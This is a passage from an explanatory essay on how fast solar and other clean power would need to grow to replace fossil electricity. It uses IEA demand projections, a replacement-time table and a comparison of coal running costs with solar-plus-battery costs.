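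Solar has also been better at meeting new demand than at replacing old plants. Energy-related emissions still rose by about 0.4% in 2025, although Evans reports that they might have peaked that year. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*, the IEA expects renewable output to grow by about 1,000 TWh a year to 2030, mostly from solar, while total demand grows by about 1,100 TWh a year. Coal will probably still be the largest single source of electricity in 2030, when fossil fuels will supply about half of the total, or 16,800 TWh.

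If demand keeps growing at that pace after 2030, the time needed to replace this fossil half depends very strongly on how fast people build:

| Growth in clean output each year | Left over to replace fossil fuels | Time to replace them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 TWh, as the IEA expects | None | Never |
| 2,000 TWh | 900 TWh | 19 years |
| 3,000 TWh | 1,900 TWh | 9 years |

Tripling the pace of building would require much cheaper clean power, including storage for the night. Price matters most at the point where new clean power becomes cheaper than running an existing coal plant. If an old coal plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run and new solar with batteries costs $50, the owner keeps burning coal. If solar with batteries costs $25, the owner saves money by closing the plant early, as long as the grid can deliver the replacement power. A discovery that made clean power cheaper than running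 existing coal plants in most countries is the most plausible way for fast research to cut emissions without broad automation.

Cheap solar power would deal with only part of the problem. Electricity supplies 23% of the energy that homes, vehicles and factories use, and technologies that already make economic sense could raise that to about 35% by 2035, according to Das (2026) in *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035*. Most of the rest comes from fuel burned in boilers, engines and furnaces, and solar power can replace that fuel only when owners switch to electric equipment.
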